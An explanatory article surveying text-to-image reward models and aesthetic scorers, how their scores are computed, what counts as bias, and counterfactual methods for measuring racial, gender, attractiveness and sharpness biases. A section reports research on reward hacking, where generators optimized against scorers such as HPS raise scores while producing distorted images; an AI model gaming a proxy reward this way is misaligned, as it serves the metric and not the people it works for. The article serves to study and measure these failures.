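# What Text-to-Image Reward Models Score Highly: Systematic Biases in Image Preference and Aesthetic Scorers

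## How an image reward model produces a score

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL·E or Midjourney, turns a written prompt into a picture. Most of these models start from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture on every run, some much better than others. People can sort the pictures by eye, but this is slow and costs money, and since about 2021 researchers have built models to do it automatically. These image reward models, or scorers, take an image, usually with its prompt, and return a single number meant to express how good the image is. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to get a higher number.

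"Good" has at least two parts here. Faithfulness is how well the image shows what the prompt asked for, and visual appeal is how good it looks to people regardless of the prompt. An image can have one without the other, but a single score has to cover both. That score can also come to depend on features that are part of neither, such as the colour palette or the race of the person shown.

### Measuring the match between words and picture

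Most scorers start from CLIP, a vision-language model with two neural networks, one for images and one for text. *CLIPScore* (Hessel et al., 2021) used a version trained on 400 million image–caption pairs from the web to tell which caption belonged to which image. A pretrained model that a scorer is built on is called its backbone.

HPSv2, a scorer from 2023, shows the steps plainly. The CLIP model that Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, used as a backbone accepts images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 keeps less than 5 per cent of its pixel count. The image network cuts the reduced picture into 256 small squares and condenses them into a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers. The text network reads up to 77 tokens (words or fragments of words) and produces a vector of the same length. The score depends on the angle between the two:

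cos(c, v) = (c · v) / (|c| |v|)

Here c is the text vector and v is the image vector. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. HPSv2's score is this cosine multiplied by 100.

CLIPScore, the oldest of the scorers in common use, applies a similar rule to CLIP without any further training:

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Hessel and colleagues proposed CLIPScore for judging captions, where the image stays fixed and the text varies. Researchers on image generation instead fix the text and vary the image. *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023) uses the formula with a small CLIP variant, ViT-B/32. The possible range is 0 to 2.5 (*A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, 2025), but in practice images score within a narrow part of it. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu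 and colleagues (2023) computed plain CLIP similarities for six generators, and the averages ran from 0.20 to 0.28, or about 0.51 to 0.69 after multiplying by CLIPScore's factor of 2.5. Generators that people ranked far apart can therefore have average scores only a few hundredths apart.

An aesthetic predictor scores an image without using the prompt. The best-known one comes from LAION, an organisation that publishes open image datasets. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a linear model on top of CLIP, which means that it multiplies each number in the image vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results. According to Wu and colleagues, its training data included AVA, a collection of people's ratings of photographs, and Simulacra, a similar collection for generated images. Because the model is linear, a given shift in the image vector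 changes the score by the same amount for every picture, whatever the prompt.

### Fitting the number to people's choices

Cosine similarity measures how well an image matches its prompt, which is only part of what people care about. Preference-trained scorers therefore start with a backbone and adjust it to make its scores agree better with people's choices between images for the same prompt.

PickScore is a clear case. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, computed the score as the inner product of the text vector and the image vector, times a scaling constant T that CLIP learns during training. Given two images with scores s₁ and s₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

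P(1 over 2) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)))

and the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice.

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports PickScores of 20.52 and 20.03 for two AI-generated portraits. The gap is 0.49, so the formula predicts that a person would pick the first portrait 62 per cent of the time. If a rater picks it, the loss is −ln 0.62, or about 0.48. If the rater picks the second, the loss is −ln 0.38, or about 0.97. Either way, training raises the score of the chosen image and lowers that of the rejected one, but the gradient on each score is larger after the less likely choice (0.62 rather than 0.38 in magnitude). Pick-a-Pic also let users declare a tie, which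 splits the target equally between the two images. The loss for this pair would then be only about 0.03, because the scores are already close.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two images for the same prompt, so adding 100 to both scores changes nothing. A half-point gap between scores near 20 looks small as a percentage, but it corresponds to odds of 62 to 38 that people will prefer the higher-scoring image. The loss also uses only which image people chose, not why they chose it. If the chosen images tend to be more colourful than the rejected ones, giving colour a higher score reduces the loss, whether or not people chose the images for their colour.

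ImageReward uses the same loss on a different architecture. It is built on BLIP, another vision-language model, and combines text and image features by cross-attention, which lets the processing of each word draw on parts of the picture. A small neural network then turns the result into one number. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, BLIP predicted people's choices with 65.1 per cent accuracy and CLIP with 63.0 per cent, both trained on the full training set. The training overfitted quickly, and the best results came from freezing 70 per cent of BLIP's layers.

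HPSv2 is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on raters' rankings of four images. Each ranking yields six pairs, so 107,515 rankings gave 645,090 training choices. Wu and colleagues got 83.3 per cent accuracy on their test set when they trained the last layers of CLIP's image and text networks. Accuracy fell to 82.9 per cent when they froze the whole text network and to 78.4 per cent when they froze the image network instead. On that dataset, at least, the raters' choices taught the model mostly how to interpret images and very little about how to interpret prompts.

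MPS, from *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), scores images separately on aesthetics, semantic alignment (faithfulness), detail and overall quality. Raters also made a separate choice for each dimension. Before scoring an image on one dimension, the model masks the prompt so that only the words relevant to that dimension remain.

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) changes both the backbone and the loss. It replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a general vision-language model that processes the image and the prompt together, and adds a small network on top. The output for each image is a bell curve with a mean and a spread, so the model can represent uncertainty. The predicted preference is the formula above averaged over both images' curves. If two images' means differ by 2 and neither score has any spread, the model gives the image with the higher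 mean an 88 per cent chance of winning. With a standard deviation of 2 on each score, that drops to about 73 per cent. An annotator's odd choice on such a pair then adds less to the training loss and distorts the model less.

The new backbone improved accuracy more than the new loss did. On the HPSv3 paper's own test set, a CLIP version reached 63.5 per cent, Qwen2-VL-7B with the ordinary loss reached 76.3, and the full HPSv3 reached 76.9. The new loss, which uses bell curves, helped more on Pick-a-Pic's test set, where it raised accuracy from 70.6 to 72.8 per cent.

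### Asking for a yes

VQAScore instead uses a visual question-answering model, which takes an image and a question about it. Abdel Magid and colleagues give the question as "Does this figure show 'text'?", with the prompt in place of "text". The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" as the next word of its answer.

This method does not use human preferences, and the question concerns only whether the image is faithful to the prompt. Beauty should therefore not raise the score. But the probability comes from a network trained on ordinary images and text, so an image's looks may still influence it despite the question's wording.

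CycleReward, which Abdel Magid and colleagues also list as an alignment scorer, is still trained on pairwise comparisons, but they come from a cycle-consistency test instead of human raters. Broadly, the test measures how well one can recover the original image or text after translating it into the other form.

### Scales that do not line up

The scale of the scores depends on the scorer's design. For the two portraits above, Mannering and colleagues also report 0.79 and 0.51 from ImageReward, 9.23 and 7.55 from MPS, and 0.30 and 0.26 from HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2 whose scores here evidently were not multiplied by 100. All the scorers rate the same portrait higher, but the gaps between the two scores can't be compared across scorers.

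| Scorer | Backbone | Fitted to | Takes the prompt? | Scale of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Web image–caption pairs, no preference data | Yes | 0 to 2.5 |
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | CLIP ViT-L with a linear layer | People's ratings of single images | No | Predicted rating, nominally 1 to 10 |
| PickScore | CLIP ViT-H | 583,747 choices by users of a web app | Yes | About 20 for the two portraits |
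| ImageReward | BLIP with a small network | 136,892 compared pairs, some held out for testing | Yes | Mean near 0, variance near 1 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 645,090 choices | Yes | Generator averages of 23 to 28 |
| MPS | CLIP | 918,315 choices on four dimensions | Only the words relevant to the dimension | 7.55 and 9.23 for the two portraits |
| VQAScore | A visual question-answering model | No preference data | Yes, inside a question | 0 to 1 |
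| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B with a small network | HPDv3, with 1.17 million comparisons | Yes | Generator averages of −0.24 to 10.55 |

### What the raters were told

A preference-trained scorer predicts how raters would answer the question used to collect its training data, and that question differed between datasets.

PickScore's data comes from Pick-a-Pic, whose users typed their own prompts into a web app, saw two images, and chose one or declared a tie. They were given almost no guidance on how to choose. Mannering and colleagues quote the instruction as "Click the image you personally prefer", and Kirstain and colleagues similarly describe the task as selecting a preferred option. Kirstain and colleagues regard the lack of imposed criteria as a strength because the people judging the pictures were the ones who had wanted them.

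ImageReward's raters followed a long document that defined good output in terms of "image-text alignment, fidelity, and harmlessness". Fidelity meant above all that things should have the right form, such as one horn on a unicorn and two legs on Spider-Man. Harmlessness covered pornographic, violent and demeaning content. When the criteria conflicted, fidelity and harmlessness usually took priority over alignment. Raters first scored each image on seven-point scales and then ranked the four to nine images for the prompt. The system rejected any ranking that contradicted their earlier scores.

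The HPD datasets, used to train the HPS scorers, mixed several criteria. For HPDv2, Wu and colleagues asked raters to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", then told them to weigh prompt alignment and image quality, usually favouring quality when the two conflicted. For most of HPDv3, Ma and colleagues had raters choose by aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence. The rest came from Midjourney, where users picked their favourite of four images.

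A scorer's accuracy measures how well it predicts the preferences of one set of raters, under one set of instructions, on one kind of prompt. As one would expect, PickScore and ImageReward each did better than the other on its own test set. On Pick-a-Pic's test set, Kirstain and colleagues found PickScore right 70.5 per cent of the time and ImageReward 61.1 per cent. On ImageReward's test set, Xu and colleagues found ImageReward ahead, 65.1 per cent to 62.8. The different instructions may explain this, but the prompts, images and backbones also differed, and Kirstain and colleagues left separating these factors to future work. HPSv3 is an exception, scoring 72.8 per cent on Pick-a-Pic, above PickScore, but it has a far larger backbone and was trained on 1.5 million pairs.

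The highest accuracy a scorer can reach is also low, because people often disagree about which image in a pair is better. Wu and colleagues found that individual raters agreed with one another on 78.1 per cent of HPDv2 pairs and only 65.3 per cent of ImageReward pairs.

### Where the scores go

The oldest large-scale use is data filtering. The LAION predictor helped filter the training data for Stable Diffusion, so it influenced what a very popular generator learned to draw. It has also influenced later scorers. When Ma and colleagues collected real photographs for HPDv3, they kept only the 10 per cent with the highest aesthetic scores in each subject category, a total of 57,759 images. They applied the cut by category because some subjects, such as products, inherently score lower, and a single threshold would have removed a disproportionate share of them for reasons that had little to do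 with the quality of the photographs.

Best-of-n selection means generating n images and keeping the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues made 100 images for each of 100 prompts by combining five noise samples with twenty prompt templates. Human judges preferred PickScore's pick to an image from the plain prompt in 71.4 per cent of cases, and to the aesthetic predictor's pick in 85.1 per cent. The judges were the researchers' friends and colleagues, which is a reason for some caution. Xu and colleagues ran a best-of-64 test that measured gains in both human preference and score. People preferred ImageReward's picks to the unselected baseline in 73.3 per cent of comparisons, and PickScore's picks in 72.2 per cent. The average ImageReward score, however, rose by 1.23 points for ImageReward's picks and by 0.60 for PickScore's, because evaluating a scorer's selections with that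 same scorer exaggerates their quality.

To rank generators, researchers average each one's scores over a fixed list of prompts. HPSv2's benchmark has 3,200 prompts and HPSv3's has 12,000. Ma and colleagues report a rank correlation with human judgement of 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPSv2 and 0.30 for CLIP, though on a benchmark they built themselves. The pairwise loss never compares images across prompts, so scores can include an offset specific to each prompt. Comparing averages is safer when every generator is given the same prompts, because these offsets then cancel out. In Xu and colleagues' tests, DALL·E 2 averaged 0.21 on prompts from real users and 0.54 on captions of everyday photographs, and one cannot tell from these averages alone how much of the difference comes from the images and how much from the prompts.

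Fine-tuning uses the score as a training signal for the generator. Xu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 by passing the gradient of ImageReward's score back through the late steps of image generation, and people preferred the tuned model's images in 58.8 per cent of comparisons with the original's. Noise optimization uses the same gradient but leaves the generator unchanged, instead adjusting the random starting noise step by step in the direction that raises the score. Only the score and a term that keeps the noise realistic guide these adjustments, so the resulting changes to a picture show fairly directly what the scorer rewards.

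## What counts as a bias in a scorer

Every scorer rewards some properties over others, and that alone does not make it biased. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) uses "bias" for any deviation from a standard, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and not by another. In the paper's example, 7.8 per cent of workers in US aerospace engineering were women, which is a statistical bias relative to the population. Whether it is also a moral bias depends on the moral standard and on how the gap arose.

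A review of Thomas Kelly's book *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that the departure must be systematic. A scorer whose mistakes are random is inaccurate but unbiased. Kelly also allows a neutral sense of the word, in which calling a coin biased does not criticise it. *Comments on Kelly* (Berker, 2025) argues against positing that sense. If Berker is right, anyone who calls a scorer biased is criticising it and should be able to name the norm it breaks.

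### Four standards

Papers on image scorers use at least four standards for what counts as a bias, often without stating which one they use. Below, s(x, p) is the score of image x with prompt p.

A scorer can depart from human judgement. Take pairs of images for the same prompt in which x₁ has more of some property a, such as sharpness, than x₂. Let P_s be the probability that the scorer gives to x₁ winning, and P_h the share of people who actually choose x₁. Then

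bias(a) = average over pairs of [P_s(x₁ over x₂) − P_h(x₁ over x₂)]

Averaging cancels random errors but not a systematic lean towards *a*. PickScore's scores for the two AI-generated portraits in the previous section imply that 62 per cent of people would pick the first. If 62 per cent did, the pair would add nothing to the bias. If only 50 per cent did, it would add 12 percentage points.

A scorer can also depart from the prompt, whatever most people like. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, generate one image, I_o, from an ordinary prompt, and another, I_a, from a prompt p_a that asks for something unconventional, such as blur or clashing colours. The scorer fails if

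s(I_o, p_a) > s(I_a, p_a)

even though I_a is the image that shows what p_a describes. An aesthetic predictor never receives the prompt, so it will fail this way whenever the request conflicts with its idea of beauty.

The third standard is that a score should not depend on proxy cues, which are properties that go along with quality in the training data but are not part of it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), a paper on reward models for text, requires that a score not change with attributes that have no causal effect on quality, such as the length of an answer to a mathematics question. For images, this means s(x, p) = s(x′, p) whenever x′ differs from x only in the cue.

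*DynaCF* (2026), also on text, measures how far a model falls short of this. It takes the margin m = s(x₁, p) − s(x₂, p), neutralises the cue in the winner x₁, and computes the new margin m′. The change in margin, |m − m′|, measures how much the cue mattered, and a negative m′ means the preference has flipped. PickScore's margin between the two portraits was 0.49. If removing the make-up from the first lowered its score by 0.60, the margin would be −0.11 and the second portrait would win. The formula does not determine whether make-up, sharpness or beauty is part of an image's quality. Someone has to decide that first, and much of the disagreement about scorer bias is about this decision.

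Finally, a scorer can treat groups of people differently when the images are equally good:

gap = E[s | group A, quality q, prompt p] − E[s | group B, quality q, prompt p]

Here E is an average over images. Abdel Magid and colleagues estimate such gaps with a regression:

s = β₀ + β₁ · race + β₂ · gender + β₃ · (race × gender) + error

Abdel Magid and colleagues fit the regression separately for each scorer, image set and prompt, after rescaling the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A β₂ of 0.3 would mean that pictures of women score 0.3 standard deviations above matched pictures of men. The regression has no term for quality, so it relies on the matching to hold quality constant. They acknowledge that their matched images sometimes also differ in earrings, facial hair or background.

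### The same cases under each standard

| What the scorer does | Departs from human judgement? | Departs from the prompt? | Relies on a proxy cue? | Group gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores a sharper photograph higher; the prompt is "a photo" | No, if most people prefer it | No | Only if sharpness is not part of quality | No |
| Scores a sharp image above a blurred one; the prompt asks for blur | Depends on whose judgement | Yes | Yes | No |
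| Scores a more attractive face higher; the prompt is "a person" | No | No | Yes, if beauty is not part of picture quality | Not directly |
| Scores a man above a woman; the prompt is "an aerospace engineer" | Unknown without human votes | Only if the score is meant to measure faithfulness alone | Yes | Yes |

Scorers differ even in whether they reward sharpness, which seems the least controversial quality to reward. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, blurred 210 real photographs of faces and scored them with the prompt "a photo". Xu's index of the penalty for blurring was +0.44 for the LAION predictor, +0.16 for ImageReward, −0.01 for HPSv2 and −0.35 for PickScore, which gave heavily blurred photographs higher scores than the originals. Only the signs are comparable across scorers. If most people prefer the sharp originals, PickScore departs from human judgement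 here and the LAION predictor does not. Xu did not compare the scores with people's votes, so that preference is an assumption.

When a prompt asks for blur, the person who wrote it and a panel of raters may want different things. Guo and colleagues started with photographs that had deliberate effects, generated a clean picture of the same content, and scored both against a caption that described the effect. For intentional blur, HPSv3 scored the clean pictures about 8 points higher, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. Some of that gap may come from other differences between real photographs and generated images. The scores are still wrong if the prompt is the standard, but they may agree with human judgement, since raters who put quality first, as HPDv2's instructions usually required, might also have picked the clean pictures.

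Attractive faces are the reverse case, because people and scorers agree. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces. Participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. They tended to rank whichever of the two real faces they found more attractive higher, even when told to judge fidelity, though the effect was stronger when they were told to judge by aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). A scorer with the same tendency agrees with its raters, and the prompt "a person" does not mention looks, so the tendency counts as a bias only under the proxy-cue standard or a rule like Mannering and colleagues' proposal that attractiveness should count only when the prompt requests it.

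A scorer's preference for one gender can be a bias even when it matches occupational statistics. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that scorers gave higher scores to male faces for male-dominated occupations and to female faces for female-dominated ones. If the image shows only a face, gender is some evidence about the person's job, and the effect weakened on images with uniforms and workplaces. But a generated picture of an engineer has no true occupation to predict, and a woman satisfies the prompt as well as a man does. The statistics also don't explain the whole pattern, because scorers still gave male faces higher scores for many majority-female occupations, while the reverse did not happen for majority-male ones.

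### Is copying the raters' taste a bias?

One could defend a scorer that favours attractive faces as follows:

1. A preference-trained scorer has one task, which is to predict which of two images people will choose.
2. Its accuracy is how well its predictions match those choices.
3. If people tend to choose attractive faces, giving those faces higher scores improves the match.
4. Something is biased only if it departs systematically from the standard for its task.
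5. For this task, the standard is people's choices.

So a scorer that copies its raters' taste is accurate, and therefore not biased.

Kirstain and colleagues come close to this view when they describe user preferences as a basis for "unbiased analysis" of generators. They also report that PickScore predicted users' choices better than human experts, who were right 68.0 per cent of the time. Even Guo and colleagues, who criticize scorers, agree that the scorers do what their makers claimed, and say the problem is the task itself.

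The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but overall accuracy is weak evidence that a particular scorer copies its raters. PickScore's accuracy is 70.5 per cent, and its many errors may or may not lean in one direction. On a test set with few faces, a scorer could greatly exaggerate people's liking for attractive ones and lose almost no accuracy. The comparison with human experts is also less impressive than it sounds, because the experts did not know what users had in mind when writing their prompts.

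Treating people's choices as the standard is harder to defend once researchers use the score to measure quality. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) report in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that computer vision researchers commonly treat a LAION score of 6.5 as the mark of a high-quality image. Danks and London use the term "interpretation bias" for this kind of mismatch between the information an algorithm produces and the information its user needs. A score may mean that the scorer's raters would probably pick an image, while the reader takes it to mean that the image is better. It is harder to call this the reader's mistake when the scorer's makers recommend that reading, as Kirstain and colleagues do in proposing PickScore for evaluating generators.

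Selecting images by score can also exaggerate a majority preference. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer the more attractive of two otherwise equal faces. A perfectly calibrated scorer would rate that face ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. Best-of-n selection would then keep it every time, although 40 per cent of people preferred the other.

A separate objection is that the raters are not the users. Taylor and colleagues trace the LAION predictor's training ratings mainly to English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts. Guo and colleagues report that about 89 per cent of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40. To qualify, annotators had to agree with professional artists 80 per cent of the time, and training used only pairs on which the annotators' agreement exceeded 95 per cent confidence. The confidence filter removes the pairs on which tastes differ most. Danks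 and London give the parallel case of a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh, which may be unbiased for Pittsburgh but biased for the United States as a whole.

This objection applies less to PickScore, because its labels come from the people who wrote the prompts. But a new user still gets scores based on the mixed tastes of 4,375 earlier users. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) describes both PickScore and HPSv2 as population-level signals, and notes that they may rank the same images differently because their training data differ. Each could be accurate for its own raters, so a third person cannot tell from accuracy alone which ranking to trust.

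Recruiting a more representative panel would not help when average taste overrides an explicit request. Mannering and colleagues gave the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" to PixArt-α, an image generator, and used noise optimization to raise the HPSv2.1 score. The faces' predicted attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. Guo and colleagues accept majority taste as a reasonable default when the user specifies nothing, and object only when it overrides what the user asked for. They answer the objection that such requests mostly describe technical flaws by arguing that, of the twelve properties they tested, only clarity could involve one. Even blur can be deliberate, since photographers use it to convey motion or emotion.

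Accuracy against human ratings measures only how closely a scorer follows its raters' judgement. A scorer can match its raters perfectly and still ignore the prompt, rely on a proxy cue or score groups unequally.

### Bias in the score and failure in training

A generator trained hard against a scorer can produce very bad images with very high scores. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao et al., 2026) defines reward hacking as optimizing an imperfect proxy until performance on the true objective gets worse. In image generation, scores rise while people judge the images to be worse (*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, 2026). This over-optimization requires a search for high scores, whereas a scoring bias appears on ordinary images that nobody made or changed to raise their score.

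The line between bias and over-optimization is not sharp, because a scorer will still overrate over-optimized images when they are saved and scored like any others. The distinction depends on whether the error also occurs on images that were not produced by optimizing against the scorer.

Hong and colleagues' experiments show why both kinds of test are necessary. They trained Janus-Pro, an image generator, to maximise its HPS score and got over-saturated colours, distorted objects and duplicated limbs. They then scored 202 pairs of fixed images, each pairing a clean image with one containing visible errors of this kind. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, about what chance would give. An aesthetic predictor did so in only 84, and chance would produce a result at least that lopsided about 2 times in 100. The aesthetic predictor therefore seems to have a mild scoring bias towards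 malformed images, whereas HPS shows little preference either way. That is enough to cause trouble in training, because the generator can raise its score in other ways without losing points for malformed limbs. The over-saturated colours suggest that HPS rewards saturation, but only a test on fixed images can confirm that.

A scoring error can also be mistaken for reward hacking. Xu calls PickScore's higher scores for blurred photographs a mild "reward-hacking signature", but Xu edited existing photographs and did not train a generator, so by the distinction above this is a scoring error.

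Best-of-n selection only chooses among existing images, so any skew in its picks comes from the scores or the pool of candidates. It can make a tiny skew in the scores much more visible in the selected images. Xu found that HPSv2's scores barely responded to changes in skin lightness on real faces, yet keeping the highest-scoring of four images made the selected skin tones 4.3 degrees lighter on a standard scale than random selection did.

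Noise optimization is harder to classify because it can move an image well outside the generator's normal range. Abdel Magid and colleagues therefore also optimized images for fine detail alone, an objective that uses no training data, to see how much change optimization causes by itself. They also optimized images to lower the reward score, and compared the optimization results with scores on fixed images. For race, the two kinds of evidence agree. HPS and ImageReward scored images of White people highest in the matched sets, and optimizing to raise either score shifted images of other people towards White-looking faces. The finding that PickScore sexualizes women comes only from optimization, because the matched sets compare races and genders, not states of dress.

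## How biases are measured by changing one thing at a time

The cleanest way to learn whether a scorer rewards some property is to change that property in an image, leave everything else alone, and see how far the score moves. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, set this out for reward models that score text. For images, the same definition reads

effect = E[s(x¹, p) − s(x⁰, p)]

Here x¹ is an image with the property, x⁰ is the same image without it, p is the prompt, and E is an average over many images. Usually only one of the two images exists. For example, a photograph of a woman has no counterpart taken at the same moment in which her skin is lighter. Researchers work around this in four ways: they compare different existing images, build sets of lookalike people, have a generative model edit an image, or change the pixels themselves.

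### Comparing images that already exist

The easiest method is a corpus comparison, in which researchers score a large collection, split it by the property, and subtract one average from the other. Reber and colleagues call this the naive method because it measures a correlation, and collecting more data does not turn a correlation into a causal effect. In their example, the most negative texts in a collection also contain more typos. A reward model that gives lower scores for typos, regardless of sentiment, will then appear to penalize negative sentiment.

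When the property comes in degrees, such as skin lightness, the equivalent is a regression:

s = β₀ + β₁a + error

where a is the amount of the property and β₁ is the change in score per unit of it. If some other feature also affects the score and is missing from the regression, the estimate comes out as

estimated β₁ = true β₁ + γδ

where γ is that feature's effect on the score and δ is how much of the feature comes along, on average, with each extra unit of a.

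An example with invented numbers shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose four portraits of different people have skin lightness of 40, 50, 60 and 70, on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and score 5.0, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.6. The slope is +0.02 per unit, so ten units of lightness seem to be worth 0.2 points. Now lighten the skin in each portrait by ten units, touch nothing else, and score it again. Then start from the original and darken the skin by ten units. Say every lightened portrait loses 0.10 points and every darkened one loses 0.06. These are within-image differences:

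dᵢ(a) = s(xᵢ edited by a, p) − s(xᵢ, p)

Whatever stays fixed in portrait i, such as the sitter, the lens and the background, contributes equally to both terms and cancels. Both differences are negative, so lightening the skin does not raise the score. Going from ten units darker to ten units lighter changes the score by −0.04, or −0.002 per unit. The remaining +0.022 of the regression slope has to come from something else that differs between the portraits. Perhaps the lighter-skinned sitters were photographed in a studio.

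Taylor and colleagues had little choice but to work with a corpus, since they studied about 1.2 billion images that the LAION predictor had already filtered. They searched the captions for words that name groups of people and asked whether each word turned up more often than chance among images scoring 6.5 or higher. Their measure was pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [P(word and high score) / (P(word) × P(high score))]

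A PMI of 0 means no association. Captions that mention African or Asian people cleared the threshold relatively more often than captions that mention Europeans or Caucasians. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor may favour images of African and Asian people, or that people may not mention whiteness when they write captions, which would leave most pictures of white people uncounted. The search is also crude, since a pattern meant to find white people will match "white" in a caption about a white dress. PMI also doesn't show how much data it is based on. The patterns for white and Latino people both had a PMI of −0.95, but 9,617 high-scoring captions matched the pattern for white people and only 26 matched the pattern for Latino people.

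A corpus comparison still shows directly which pictures get through a filter and into a training set, but it is weak evidence about why they do.

### Matched people

A matched set controls for more, because its pictures show people who differ in race or gender but share a pose, a setting and as much else as possible. Abdel Magid and colleagues used three collections of such sets: CausalFace, whose faces vary by race, gender, age and pose; SocialCounterfactuals, which shows people in occupational settings; and PAIRS, which covers a range of professions and environments. Besides running the regression on race and gender described earlier, they ranked the images within each set by score and averaged the ranks for each racial group.

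Ranks can show a consistent order even when the score gaps are tiny, but they hide the size of those gaps. A group that loses by 0.01 points every time gets the same average rank as one that loses by a full point, so judging whether an ordering matters also requires the regression.

The design does not control for other differences between the matched pictures, such as earrings. The formula above shows how these differences affect the results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of the women in a set and 5 per cent of the men wear earrings, and that earrings add 0.2 points to a score. Earrings then account for 0.11 points of the gap between women and men. Using three collections gives some protection, because a chance difference in one is less likely to recur in the others, but not much if image generators all tend to draw women with earrings.

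A deeper problem with race, which Abdel Magid and colleagues also raise, is that a true counterfactual is not well defined. It is fairly clear what it means for a photograph to be the same but blurrier, but much less clear which features of a face, its hair and its surroundings should change to show "the same person" of another race. Different answers will give different sizes of effect.

One compromise is to keep a real photograph and replace only the face. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) does this to test models that answer questions about images, rather than scorers. The clothing and background come from the original photograph and should stay the same. Even so, the paper lists unintended changes within the face, and possible changes outside it, as a limitation. It also warns that the disparities it finds hold under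 its own standardised edits and are not estimates of bias across natural images.

### Edits by a generative model

A generative editor can change many more properties than a face swap can. Mannering and colleagues edited 100 face photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits labeled for 40 attributes, including "young", "pale skin" and "attractive". They used a diffusion autoencoder, a model that compresses an image into a code and can redraw the image from an altered code. For each face and attribute they drew four random edit strengths between −0.5 and 0.5, which gave 16,000 images, and then computed the correlation between edit strength and score.

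Assigning edit strengths to faces at random is a good choice here because differences between faces then add noise to the correlation but do not push it in a particular direction. The correlation measures how reliably the score follows the edit, but not how many points the edit changes it by.

The weakness of this design is that the editor may change more than the intended attribute. Mannering and colleagues admit that it may also change the quality of the picture or properties that go with attractiveness. An editor trained on mostly attractive faces might also draw them better. The researchers therefore checked their main result on unedited photographs, where HPSv3's scores still rose with people's ratings of attractiveness. That check is a corpus comparison and has that design's problems, but the two designs are unlikely to fail in the same way.

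Reber and colleagues offer a solution to part of this problem. They had a language model rewrite texts to flip one attribute, such as sentiment, and found that it also corrected typos and tidied the formatting. When they flipped the sentiment and then flipped it back, the rewards did not return to their original values, as they would have if only the sentiment had changed. They therefore compare the first rewrite with the second instead of with the original, so that the language model has rewritten both texts.

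The same method should work for image editors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of an older man scores 5.0. An editor makes him look younger, and the score rises to 5.5. The same editor then makes him look older again, and that version scores 5.2. Comparing the younger version with the original suggests that youth adds 0.5 points, but comparing it with the other edited version gives only 0.3. The remaining 0.2 comes from the editor redrawing the face, perhaps because it smooths the skin.

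Reber and colleagues prove that this works under two assumptions. The editor's side effects must not depend on the direction of the edit, and they must add to the reward separately from the attribute. The first assumption is doubtful for faces. If making someone look younger smooths the skin and making them look older roughens it, the effect of smoothness does not cancel, though smoothness may be part of looking young rather than a side effect. Mannering and colleagues get some of the same protection without a second edit by comparing edited images with one another. This cancels anything the editor does equally to every image, but not changes that grow with the strength of the edit.

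### Changing the pixels: Xu's audit

Changing pixels by a fixed rule, rather than with a generative editor, gives the tightest control. Xu's August 2026 audit changes skin lightness this way in 210 real photographs and 54 synthetic faces, and scores the images with the LAION predictor, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2. The photographs come from FairFace, a collection labeled by race and gender, with 30 from each of its seven population groups. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL made the synthetic faces.

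Xu converted each image to CIELAB, a colour system that separates lightness from hue, and shifted the lightness of the skin by up to 15 units in each direction. This gave seven versions of every face, including the original, all with the same pose, background and expression. No shift pushed a pixel past pure black or pure white.

Plotting the average within-image difference against the size of the shift gives a curve for each scorer, and Xu summarises it with two numbers taken at its ends. The fidelity index measures how far the original scores above its most altered versions. The asymmetry compares the lightest version with the darkest. Leaving aside any rescaling, they amount to

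fidelity index = −[d(+15) + d(−15)] / 2

asymmetry = d(+15) − d(−15)

If a scorer gives higher scores to lighter skin, the curve slopes upward and the asymmetry is positive; the asymmetry is negative if it gives higher scores to darker skin. If it gives lower scores to any departure from the original, the curve is an upside-down U, with a positive fidelity index and an asymmetry near zero. In the invented example with four portraits, where the shift was ten units, the fidelity index would be 0.08 and the asymmetry −0.04.

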